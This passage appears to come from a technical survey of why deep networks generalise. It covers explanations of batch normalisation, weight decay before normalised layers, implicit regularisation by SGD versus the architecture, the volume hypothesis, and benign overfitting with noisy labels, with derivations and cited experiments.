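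### A smoother loss, larger steps or useful noise

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the original explanation by creating covariate shift. They trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and added random noise, with a mean and variance that changed at every step, after each batch normalisation layer. This made the signals less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, but the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. The same noise prevented the network without batch normalisation from training at all. The original explanation still appears in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

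Santurkar's group propose instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. Let g₁, …, gₘ be the rates at which the loss changes with one unit's values for the m images in a batch. They prove that after normalisation the squared length of this gradient is at most

(γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (g₁ + … + gₘ)²/m − (g₁x̂₁ + … + gₘx̂ₘ)²/m)

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all the values together or stretch them by the same factor. Normalisation cancels both changes, so they don't affect the loss. The factor γ²/σ² could outweigh the reduction from subtracting these terms if σ were small, but Santurkar and colleagues found that σ tended to be large in practice.

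A smoother loss is a good explanation for faster training, but it explains better generalisation less directly. Santurkar et al. trained a VGG network that reached 83% test accuracy with batch normalisation and 80% without it. With data augmentation, the figures were 92% and 88%. They suggest that smoothness may lead training to solutions that are less sensitive to changes in the weights, but leave testing this to future work.

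Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) argue in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that batch normalisation helps mainly by allowing larger steps. They trained a 110-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, it trained at a step size of 0.1 for 165 passes through the data. Without it, signals grew out of control from layer to layer, and training succeeded only at a step size of 0.0001, over about 2,400 passes. When the normalised network also trained at 0.0001, its test accuracy was no better than that of the unnormalised one. At 0.003, its accuracy fell between its accuracies at 0.0001 and 0.1. They argue that larger steps help by making SGD noisier. The average squared error of a step is at most η²C/m, where η is the step size, m is the number of images in a batch, and C measures how much the gradients of individual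 images differ.

Bjorck and colleagues found the same pattern with group normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within a single image and so adds no batch noise. Test accuracy was 93.12% at a step size of 0.1 and 84.51% at 0.0001. Large steps can therefore bring most of the benefit even when the other images in the batch don't affect an image's activations.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, nevertheless make a good case that batch noise contributes. A simple calculation for a linear unit shows how. If the unit's values have standard deviation s over the whole training set, the mean of a random batch of m values scatters with variance s²/m. Dividing by s and multiplying by γ turns this into noise of variance γ²/m in the output. As with dropout, the noise adds its variance to the average squared error. Leaving aside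 the noise in the standard deviation, this gives

average squared error = squared error with fixed mean and variance + γ²/m

Batch noise acts as a penalty on the scale γ. Luo et al. derive a more general penalty for ReLU units. Both penalties are inversely proportional to the batch size, so they are an eighth as strong with batches of 1,024 images as with batches of 128.

Luo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lowered accuracy, even though they increased the step size in proportion, and a little dropout recovered much of the lost accuracy. They then removed most of the noise by estimating the mean and variance from 10,000 images, and explicitly added the penalty they had derived. This network did better than one with ordinary batch normalisation. They also tested weight normalisation, which divides each unit's weights by their length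 and uses no batch averages. Adding dropout to a network with weight normalisation raised its accuracy from 90% to 93%, close to the result with batch normalisation. Luo and colleagues treat the noise in different units as independent, which is unlikely to hold exactly in a deep network, but the experiments show that other regularisers can replace much of the benefit of batch noise.

### Weight decay before a normalised layer

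Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by the same positive number leaves its normalised output unchanged. If we double the weights in the four-image example, the values become 2, 14, 14 and 18, with mean 12 and standard deviation 6, and the normalised values are again −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that weight decay on these weights cannot make the function simpler, because arbitrarily small weights can compute the same function.

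Weight decay does change how fast the network learns. Weights that are a times as long have a gradient that is 1/a times as large, so a step of SGD changes their direction, which is all that affects the output, 1/a² times as much. The effective step size is therefore

η / ‖w‖²

Weights that are ten times as long turn a hundred times more slowly. Under plain SGD without weight decay, they can only grow. The loss does not depend on their length, so the gradient is perpendicular to them, and by Pythagoras' theorem each step makes them longer:

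‖w‖² (new) = ‖w‖² (old) + η² · ‖g‖²

This growth gradually lowers the effective step size. In *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, Arora, Li and Lyu (2018) prove that gradient descent on such weights approaches a point of zero gradient even with a fixed, untuned step size.

With weight decay, growth and shrinkage eventually balance. Chou's formula puts ‖w‖² at about ηC/(2λ), where C is the average squared length of the updates before multiplication by η. For weights before a normalised layer, C falls as they grow, in proportion to 1/‖w‖². Writing C = C₀/‖w‖² and solving for ‖w‖² gives

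‖w‖² = √(ηC₀ / (2λ)), so the effective step size is √(2ηλ / C₀)

Only the product of the learning rate η and the weight-decay coefficient λ matters, which fits D'Angelo and colleagues' finding that this product largely determines test error. In van Laarhoven's experiments on CIFAR-10, the best η was inversely proportional to λ. When the weights were reset to length 1 after every step, λ made almost no difference unless it was very large.

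Guodong Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct test in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018). With data augmentation, weight decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 73.61% to 77.73%. Nearly all of this gain came from the layers with batch normalisation, where the penalty cannot restrict the function. They then trained a network without weight decay and, after every epoch, rescaled each layer's weights to match their norm at the same point in the run with weight decay. Although this rescaling changes only the effective step size and not the network's predictions, it closed almost all of the accuracy gap.

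This explanation does not cover every weight in a normalised network. The last layer usually has no normalisation after it, and *FixNorm* (2021) cites earlier results in which weight decay on that layer made a clear difference. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that weight decay on γ and β can regularise a residual network, because some paths from these parameters to the output have no further normalisation.

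### Networks without batch normalisation

If batch normalisation acts partly as a regulariser, a network without it should need more regularisation from other sources. In *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, Brock, De and Smith (2021) designed residual networks without batch normalisation. To keep signals under control, each block divides its input by a standard deviation calculated in advance and multiplies its output by a small constant. The networks also standardise each unit's incoming weights to a mean of zero and a fixed variance. With added regularisation from dropout and stochastic depth, they matched batch-normalised networks on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024.

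Brock, De and colleagues (2021) went further in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, capping each unit's gradient relative to the size of its weights. This kept training stable with larger batches and stronger augmentation. Their best network reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. The networks relied on heavy regularisation, with dropout rates from 0.2 for the smallest to 0.5 for the largest. They report that without explicit regularisation such networks "tend to dramatically overfit". Stronger augmentation raised the smallest network's accuracy from 81.3% to 83.6%. Adding batch normalisation to the same architectures slightly lowered accuracy.

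The advantage of the unnormalised networks was clearer with more data. After training on 300 million labelled images and then on ImageNet, residual networks without batch normalisation beat those with it in every comparison, typically by about 1 point. Brock and colleagues suggest that regularisation is unnecessary on such a large data set and may stop a network from using its full capacity. But their networks keep at least one effect of batch normalisation. They standardise the weights, so multiplying a unit's weights by a constant still leaves its output unchanged.

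Guodong Zhang's group also trained networks without batch normalisation, using K-FAC, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to adjust each step. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with weight decay and without data augmentation.

| Network | Optimiser | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | SGD | 84.87% | 88.85% |
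| VGG16 | K-FAC | 89.81% | 89.77% |
| ResNet32 | SGD | 86.63% | 90.65% |
| ResNet32 | K-FAC | 90.64% | 90.91% |

With weight decay, batch normalisation raised accuracy by 4 points under SGD but barely changed it under K-FAC. Switching to K-FAC did not remove the benefit on its own, since without weight decay batch normalisation still raised VGG16's accuracy from 83.85% to 88.17%. Guodong Zhang's group argue that weight decay under K-FAC limits how much small changes in the image can alter a network's output, which restricts the function itself.

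### How much of the benefit is regularisation

In the 2017 comparison, the whole 3-to-4-point benefit was regularisation in the broad sense, because the network fitted its training data perfectly with or without batch normalisation. It is harder to establish how much of the benefit came from batch noise and how much from larger steps. Group normalisation and the networks of Brock's group show that high accuracy does not require batch noise, but Luo's experiments suggest that the noise adds a few points of accuracy when little else regularises the network. Bjorck's comparison at equal step sizes does not cleanly separate the two effects, because the effective step size in a normalised network also depends on the length of its weights.

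*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) gives normalisation a larger role. It proves that adding normalisation layers exponentially reduces a network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input or the weights. This is a form of capacity control, but it cannot be strong enough to prevent memorisation, because the small Inception fitted every random label with its normalisation layers in place. It also cannot explain the 82% test accuracy that the same network reached without those layers.

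## Implicit regularisation: whether the optimiser or the architecture selects good solutions

The small Inception network of 2017 still generalised without explicit regularisation or batch normalisation. Other settings of its weights would fit the same training images but do badly on new ones, so something in the set-up must favour the good settings. It could be the optimiser, if SGD tends towards a particular kind of solution. It could also be the architecture, if most weight settings that fit the data are reasonable classifiers. Almost any method of finding one would then work.

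### Which exact fit SGD reaches in a linear model

Zhang and colleagues turned to linear models, where one can calculate the solution that SGD reaches. Such a model predicts w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. If it has more weights than training examples, many weight vectors usually fit every example exactly. With squared loss, a step of SGD on example i is

w (new) = w (old) − η · eᵢ · xᵢ

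where eᵢ is the prediction minus the target. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form

w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ

Suppose training ends at an exact fit w of this form, and let v be any other exact fit. Both make the same prediction on every training input, so (v − w)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. Since w is a sum of multiples of the xᵢ, v − w is also perpendicular to w, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

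‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²

Every other exact fit is therefore longer than w. SGD reaches the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data, although nothing in the loss penalises length. ∎

Suppose a linear model is trained on a single example with x = (2, 1) and target 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it, including (0, 5). Starting from zero, SGD can only reach multiples of (2, 1), and it stops at (2, 1) because 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This vector has length 2.24, whereas (0, 5) has length 5. On the new input x = (1, −2), the first solution predicts 0 and the second predicts −10.

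The proof does not depend on the random order of the examples, so gradient descent on the whole training set reaches the same point. The solution does depend on the starting weights. From (−2, 4), which also predicts 0 for the training example, SGD adds the same (2, 1) and ends at (0, 5). The solution also depends on how the model represents its inputs. If we change the units of the second input so that its value is 10 instead of 1, SGD from zero ends at about (0.1, 4.8) in the original units, which is close to (0, 5) rather than (2, 1).

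Zhang and colleagues also used linear models to question whether the curvature of the loss, one measure of sharpness, explains generalisation. In a linear model, the loss has the same curvature at every exact fit, so curvature cannot distinguish (2, 1) from (0, 5).

### The 2017 kernel experiments

Substituting the formula for w into the requirement of an exact fit gives one equation per training example:

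Kα = y, where Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ

The equations use the inputs only through their dot products, so one can replace these products with a kernel. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs by, in effect, comparing much longer lists of features. Solving the equations then gives the minimum-norm exact fit in those features without running SGD.

Zhang and colleagues solved the equations for all of MNIST in less than three minutes on a workstation with 24 processor cores, although the table of similarities took up 30 gigabytes. The solution fitted every training label exactly and had a test error of 1.2%. Test error fell to 0.6% when they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures at different scales and orientations. Adding regularisation improved neither result.

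On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel applied to the raw pixels gave a test error of 46%. Passing the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters first reduced the error to 17%, or 15% with a penalty on the weights. The small Inception did only slightly better, with an error of 14.25% without augmentation or weight decay. The random filters were not trained, so the 29-point improvement over raw pixels came from the convolutional structure.

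The MNIST results also show why minimum norm cannot be the whole explanation. The norm of the solution rose from about 220 on raw pixels to about 390 after the wavelet transform, while test error halved, so a smaller norm does not always mean better generalisation. Norms are only comparable between solutions that use the same features. Multiplying every feature by ten, for instance, would allow weights a tenth as large to make identical predictions. Minimum norm describes which solution SGD picks for a given set of features, but does not show whether those features suit the task. Zhang and colleagues called it "only a very small piece of the generalization story". Nor does a minimum-norm solution guarantee accuracy when some labels are wrong, since the harm from fitting them depends on the features.

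### Large margins in classification

The cross-entropy loss and its two-class version, the logistic loss, never reach zero, so training keeps lengthening the weight vector of a linear classifier that already separates two classes. The weights therefore never converge, but their direction may, and only the direction determines which class the classifier predicts.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified this direction. For almost every data set that a linear classifier can separate, the weights after t steps are

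w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that stays bounded

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its direction defines the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Zhao describes maximum margin as playing the role in classification that minimum norm plays in regression.

The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. A correctly classified example with score s contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e⁻ˢ. Suppose the nearest example is at distance 1 from the boundary and another is at distance 2. When the weights have length 10, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example contributes about 22,000 times as much. Later updates to the weights therefore consist almost entirely of multiples of the nearest examples. These updates turn the boundary away from those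 examples until turning it further would not increase the smallest distance.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this explains why further training can improve a classifier that already has zero training error and a tiny loss.

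*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the result holds for any starting weights and any small enough step size, and extends to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear functions. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li (2020) extended it to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without thresholds are an example. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li also found that normalised margins kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR.

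These theorems describe the solution but don't bound its test error. They also apply to random labels that the model can separate, where the maximum-margin classifier does no better than guessing on new images. A large margin is not a reliable sign of a good network, since the spectral-norm margin bound ranked ordinary networks worse than chance in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Soudry and colleagues stress that the bias towards the maximum-margin solution is specific to gradient descent. Adam has a different bias, yet networks trained with it also generalise.

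### Early stopping

Early stopping changes which parts of the data a model fits. In a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent from zero fits each direction in the data at its own speed. After t steps, the fitted share of the target along a direction in which the loss has curvature s is

1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ

After 50 steps, gradient descent has fitted 99.5% of the target along a direction with ηs = 0.1, but only 5% along one with ηs = 0.001. Stopping then largely ignores the directions in which the inputs vary little, much as a weight penalty would. This helps if those directions carry mostly noise.

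In the 2017 experiments, early stopping could have added at most a few points of test accuracy on ImageNet. The networks were far better than chance at the end of training, so early stopping is not why they generalised. Soudry's result is a reason to continue training after the training error reaches zero, because the margin can still grow.

### Training without random batches

Many researchers have attributed the success of SGD to the noise from its small random batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by computing every step on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained ResNet-18 with weight decay and random flips and crops. To keep batch normalisation from adding noise, they computed its averages over fixed blocks of images.

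| Training | Passes through the data | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With clipping, gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

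The 20-point gap in the first two rows is too high an estimate of what batch noise contributed to test accuracy, because the full-batch network was trained for 1/390 as many steps and did not fit its training data well. Longer training and clipping, which caps the length of the gradient at each step, brought its training loss close to that of SGD. The gap in test accuracy was then about two points, which is a better estimate.

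A penalty closed the rest of the gap. Earlier analyses had shown that SGD with a finite step size behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(w) + (η/4) · average of ‖g_b‖² over the batches

where g_b is the gradient of the loss on batch b. The extra term favours weights at which the loss is nearly flat for each batch separately as well as for the whole training set. Geiping's group added this term explicitly. Adding it to ordinary SGD made little difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has the effect. Simple random noise was no substitute for the noise of real batches. In the original full-batch set-up, one kind lowered accuracy to 61% and another raised it only to 79%.

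The random flips and crops still added noise, so Geiping and colleagues also trained without them. The modified full-batch method then reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its usual settings and 90.07% for retuned SGD. When they replaced random augmentation with ten fixed altered copies of the data set, full-batch training reached 95.11% with no randomness after training began.

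Geiping's group reached high accuracy with full-batch training, so batch noise is not necessary for high accuracy. But they replaced the noise's effect with an explicit penalty. Full-batch training also still follows gradients, so the experiment does not show whether gradient descent itself is needed.

### Drawing weights until they fit

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared a wider range of optimisers, training VGG13 with eleven gradient methods and two that do not use gradients. With every method, the trained network generalised far better than a linear model.

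Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested optimisers with no obvious preference among solutions. The simplest is guess and check, which redraws every weight at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. On very small training sets, networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They concluded that implicit regularisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

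This supports the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well take up far more space than those that fit it but generalise poorly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains why the difference could be enormous. If one solution tolerates twice as large a change as another in each of N weights, the region around it has 2ᴺ times the volume. With a million weights, even a slight difference in tolerance could decide which kind of solution a random search finds. The paper also mentions experiments in which researchers deliberately produced solutions that fitted the training data but generalised extremely poorly. These solutions occupied much smaller regions than ordinary ones.

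### Counting the solutions

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a version of this hypothesis for networks with yes-or-no outputs. They assume that a small "teacher" network gives the correct label for every image. Let p be the probability that a large network with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. The main steps of the proof are:

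1. Guess and check finds a copy of the teacher after about 1/p draws on average. Since a copy fits any training set, the search usually ends by then.
2. A network with test error above ε fits N random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN).
3. The probability that any of the roughly 1/p candidates is this bad and still fits the data is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p.

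Bad solutions become unlikely once N is larger than ln(1/p)/ε. With exact constants, test error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N > (ln(1/p) + 3 · ln(2/δ)) / ε

The result is only useful if p is not too small. Buzaglo's group let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. Consider a two-layer network with d inputs and h hidden units, and a teacher with k hidden units. The large network copies the teacher if k of its units have exactly the teacher's weights and the outgoing weights of the other h − k units are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can take any values, because nothing they compute reaches the output. Only dk + h weights must therefore take specific values, so p is at least 1/Q^(dk + h).

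Suppose there are 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, a teacher with 5 hidden units and four possible values per weight. The large network has 101,000 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 1,500 of them. For 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 21,000 examples, while a standard bound that counts every function the large network can compute requires about 1.4 million. Although every weight setting is equally likely, functions that a small network can compute are far more likely than others because many more settings produce them. This does not establish whether such functions are simple in a useful sense.

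With random labels, no small teacher exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee of generalisation. For real photographs, the size of the teacher is unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match ResNet18's 30% test error on ImageNet if the teacher had about 241,000 weights. This is a strong assumption, since no known network of any size classifies ImageNet perfectly. Their version for imperfect teachers requires a number of examples that grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

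Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the argument to deep ReLU networks whose weights can take any value between −M and M. An exact copy of a small network then has zero volume, so they count approximate copies. Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large one width W and depth D. They first pad the small network to depth D. Its approximate copies inside the large network have three kinds of weights:

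- Weights between the copied units must lie within a short interval, of length ρ, around their original values.
- Weights from the copied units to the extra units must lie in an interval of length 2ρ′ around zero. The extra units also have strongly negative thresholds, so they output zero.
- Weights leaving the extra units are free to take any value.

With w = 10 and W = 1,000, an inner layer of the large network has a million weights. A copy restricts 100 of them to the intervals of length ρ and 9,900 to the intervals around zero, and leaves the other 990,000 free.

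Madhow and Wang then compare volumes. A network with test error of at least t fits n examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so on average the bad solutions occupy at most that fraction of the space of all weights. The approximate copies set a minimum for the volume of all solutions. The free weights contribute the same factor to both volumes and cancel, which leaves

average share of bad solutions ≤ (2M/ρ)ᵃ · (M/ρ′)ᵇ · e^(−tn)

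where a is the number of copied weights, including thresholds, and b is the number that keep the extra units silent. The share is tiny once tn is larger than a · ln(2M/ρ) + b · ln(M/ρ′). Apart from constants and logarithms, the test error of a random solution is then at most of the order of

w · d · W · D / n

The factor d allows for the fact that a deeper network may tolerate only smaller changes to its weights.

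The formula shows why a large network can adapt to data that a small network could explain, but it gives no useful guarantee for the networks of 2017. For the three-hidden-layer perceptron, W is 512, D is 3 and n is 50,000. Even if a network of width 50 and depth 3 explained CIFAR-10 perfectly, the formula would give 4.6, which is vacuous because it exceeds 1.

Madhow and Wang also allow m wrong labels, which a random solution must fit too. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, again omitting constants and logarithms. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least W times that share, so for a network of width 512 it is vacuous once one label in 512 is wrong. The 2017 networks still performed above chance with 45% of the labels wrong.

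Neither theorem applies directly to SGD, because SGD does not sample evenly from the solutions. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that the share of bad solutions shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, so an optimiser that generalised badly would have to be biased towards a very small set of solutions. Madhow and Wang describe random selection as an unrealistic learning rule that is useful because it isolates the effect of the architecture.

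### Evidence that gradient descent adds something

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison between guess and check and SGD and found that a poor choice of starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Peleg and Hein trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks that fit the images for each method. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang's group had done, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With the standard smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change.

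Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss and its gradient are nearly zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. SGD then effectively stops before it can widen the margins. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the scores but not the network's answers. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found to fit the training data, and SGD improved almost all of them.

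Random guessing is right half of the time in this task. Choosing a network at random from those that fit 16 images raised accuracy to about 83%, and using SGD to choose it added another 13 points. The architecture therefore accounts for much of the accuracy even here, but SGD finds solutions much better than typical ones.

Peleg and Hein found that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Wider networks generalised better and had larger margins when trained with SGD, but randomly sampled solutions stayed about equally good. Chiang's group had reported that width improves random solutions too, based on comparing networks with similar losses after adjusting for weight size. Peleg and Hein argue that this adjustment does not allow a fair comparison between widths, and they found the opposite trend with a different adjustment. Greater depth made random solutions worse and left SGD solutions either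 unchanged or worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can be necessary. It studies matrix factorisation, in which a model must recover a large table of numbers with a simple structure from a few measurements. The model is a product of several weight matrices, like a network without an input image. As the matrices become wider, guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the measurements, gets worse until it is no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In the simplest case, this happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are nearly independent, so fitting the measured entries gives almost no information about the rest.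 Gradient descent from small starting weights does recover the table.

This is consistent with Buzaglo's theorem, because its bound also grows with the width of the large network and becomes vacuous if the width increases while the amount of data stays fixed. Alexander's group also proved that, for linear networks with suitably normalised weights, guess and check improves with depth and eventually achieves perfect recovery. Peleg and Hein's earlier experiments had suggested that greater depth makes it worse, so the effect of depth appears to depend on the task and on how one draws the weights.

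### From sixteen images to a full training set

Guess and check is impossible on a realistic training set. Random guesses match 16 two-class labels with probability 1 in 65,536, and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels with probability 1 in 10^50,000. Random networks do not label images independently, so their chances differ, but Buzaglo and colleagues put the practical limit at a few dozen examples. Many bad classifiers fit so little data, so SGD may have more room to improve on a random choice than it would with thousands of images.

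Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this on larger data sets, using networks whose weights can take only two values. They estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, using a sampling method from statistical physics rather than drawing weights at random until some fit the data. The advantage of gradient learning over random selection generally shrank as the training set grew. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with earlier estimates on larger data sets that supported the volume hypothesis. It also agrees with the theorems, in which more data makes bad solutions rarer. It is unknown whether the trend continues for ordinary networks on all of CIFAR-10.

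For larger networks, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method for estimating the volume of the region of weight space around a trained network where its outputs barely change, and applies it to a language model with 31 million weights. Measuring the region around one solution is not enough to test the volume hypothesis, which concerns the total volume that good and bad solutions occupy, because many small regions could have a larger total volume than a few large ones.

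At full scale, the available evidence comes from changing the optimiser or the architecture, and both changes have large effects. In D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments, a larger step size alone more than halved ResNet-18's test error. In the 2017 experiments, the small Inception was far more accurate on new images than the perceptrons, although SGD fitted both to the training labels. These comparisons cannot fully separate the two influences, because changing the architecture also changes the gradients that SGD follows.

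## Fitting noise without harm: benign overfitting and double descent

When some training labels are wrong, a network that fits all of them reproduces the errors. Overfitting is called benign when fitting these errors does little or no harm to the network's predictions on new images, although on the textbook account it should ruin them.

### What the random-label test shows

People often conflate three claims: that a network can fit noise, that it does fit noise in an ordinary training set, and that doing so only slightly lowers its accuracy on new images. The 2017 random-label test shows only that networks can fit noise. When every label is random, there is nothing to learn, so the test cannot show whether fitting noise lowers accuracy on new images.

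Ordinary training sets contain some wrong labels, about 0.3% if ImageNet's hand-checked test images are representative. A network with zero training error has fitted these wrong labels too.

In the 2017 experiments with partly corrupted labels, test error stayed below the level expected from guessing but rose steadily with the level of corruption, so the noise did harm. Part of that rise would have occurred without any overfitting, because corruption also leaves fewer correct labels to learn from.

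### The noise floor

Suppose that even the best possible classifier would get a share q of the labels wrong, because nothing in the images predicts them. Every classifier then has a test error of at least q on new examples from the same source. An exact fit has zero training error, so

generalisation gap = test error − training error ≥ q − 0 = q

Any theorem that bounds the gap for a class of classifiers including this one must give a bound of at least q. With fully random labels in ten classes, q is 0.9, so the gap of about 90 points in the 2017 test is the smallest that any exact fit could have had.

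If a share p of the labels gives way to random draws from K classes, and the remaining labels are perfectly predictable, then

q = p · (K − 1)/K

With half of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn at random, the error floor q is 45% and guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a bound of twice the floor is already vacuous. With 80% redrawn (p = 0.8), a useful bound has to fall between 72% and 90%. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, concluded that any useful bound for such data needs very tight constants, and they knew of no bound that had them.

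The floor applies to test labels that are as noisy as the training labels. Many experiments measure test error on clean labels instead. If that error is e, the error on noisy ten-class labels is 0.9p + (1 − p)e. The argument is weak for nearly clean data, because if only 0.3% of labels are unpredictable, the floor is low enough to allow a useful bound.

### Kernel machines that fit noisy labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal also tested whether only deep networks can predict well after fitting their training data exactly. They trained kernel machines, the similarity-based models that Zhang and colleagues had tried in 2017, to fit the labels of six real data sets. Test error stayed stable or kept falling as the fit became exact, and stopping training early helped little or not at all.

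They then added 1% label noise to an artificial data set whose two classes lay far apart along one of 50 coordinates. The norm of the solution increased more than tenfold, but its test error was about 1%, the lowest achievable. On MNIST, kernel machines that fitted every label still did well above chance with 80% of the labels corrupted. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that a Gaussian process, a closely related method, reproduces the 2017 result on CIFAR-10, fitting the noisy labels perfectly and still generalising reasonably well.

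The growth of the norm is a problem for theories that explain generalisation by small weights. For Gaussian kernels, Belkin's group proved that if the labels are noisy, any classifier that fits n examples in d dimensions with a fixed margin on a fixed share of them has a norm of at least

A · exp(B · n^(1/d))

for some positive constants A and B. Most available bounds grow as a power of the norm, so they diverge as the training set grows, even though actual test error does not.

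The kernels also differed greatly in how easily they fitted random labels. A Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak at each training point, needed 4 passes through MNIST to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones. The smoother Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Yet their test errors were very similar, with and without added noise. How easily a method fits random labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it generalises.

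### A smooth rule with narrow spikes

A classifier that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, can still predict well if each wrong label affects only a tiny region. For example, a classifier could follow the best possible rule everywhere except very close to 5,000 mislabelled training images, where it returns the wrong label. If a new image has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in each of these regions, they add at most five errors per million images. Nearest-neighbour classification also fits every training label, but it gives each new image the label of the closest training image, so wrong labels affect much larger regions. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of new images receive a wrong label.

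A linear model can produce narrow spikes if its inputs have many weak features. Suppose each input has a few strong features, which carry the signal, and m weak ones, which are independent with mean zero and variance ε. Let uᵢ be the vector of weak features of training example i. Its squared length is close to mε, while the inner product of two such vectors from different examples has mean zero and variance mε². To fit an error eᵢ in the target of example i, the model can add

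eᵢ · uᵢ / (mε)

to its weights. This changes its prediction on example i by about eᵢ. On a new example, the corrections for all n training examples add up to a random error with variance

n · σ² · mε² / (mε)² = σ² · n/m

where σ² is the variance of the errors in the targets. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features, the model can absorb all the noise and add only about 1% of σ² to its squared test error.

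### The condition for linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm exact fit, the one that gradient descent reaches from zero. The answer depends on the covariance of the inputs. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be its eigenvalues, which are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions are left after removing the k strongest:

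r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining directions all have equal variance, both formulas simply count them. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b · n, where b is a constant above 1. Apart from constant factors, the noise then raises the squared test error above its minimum by

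σ² · (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

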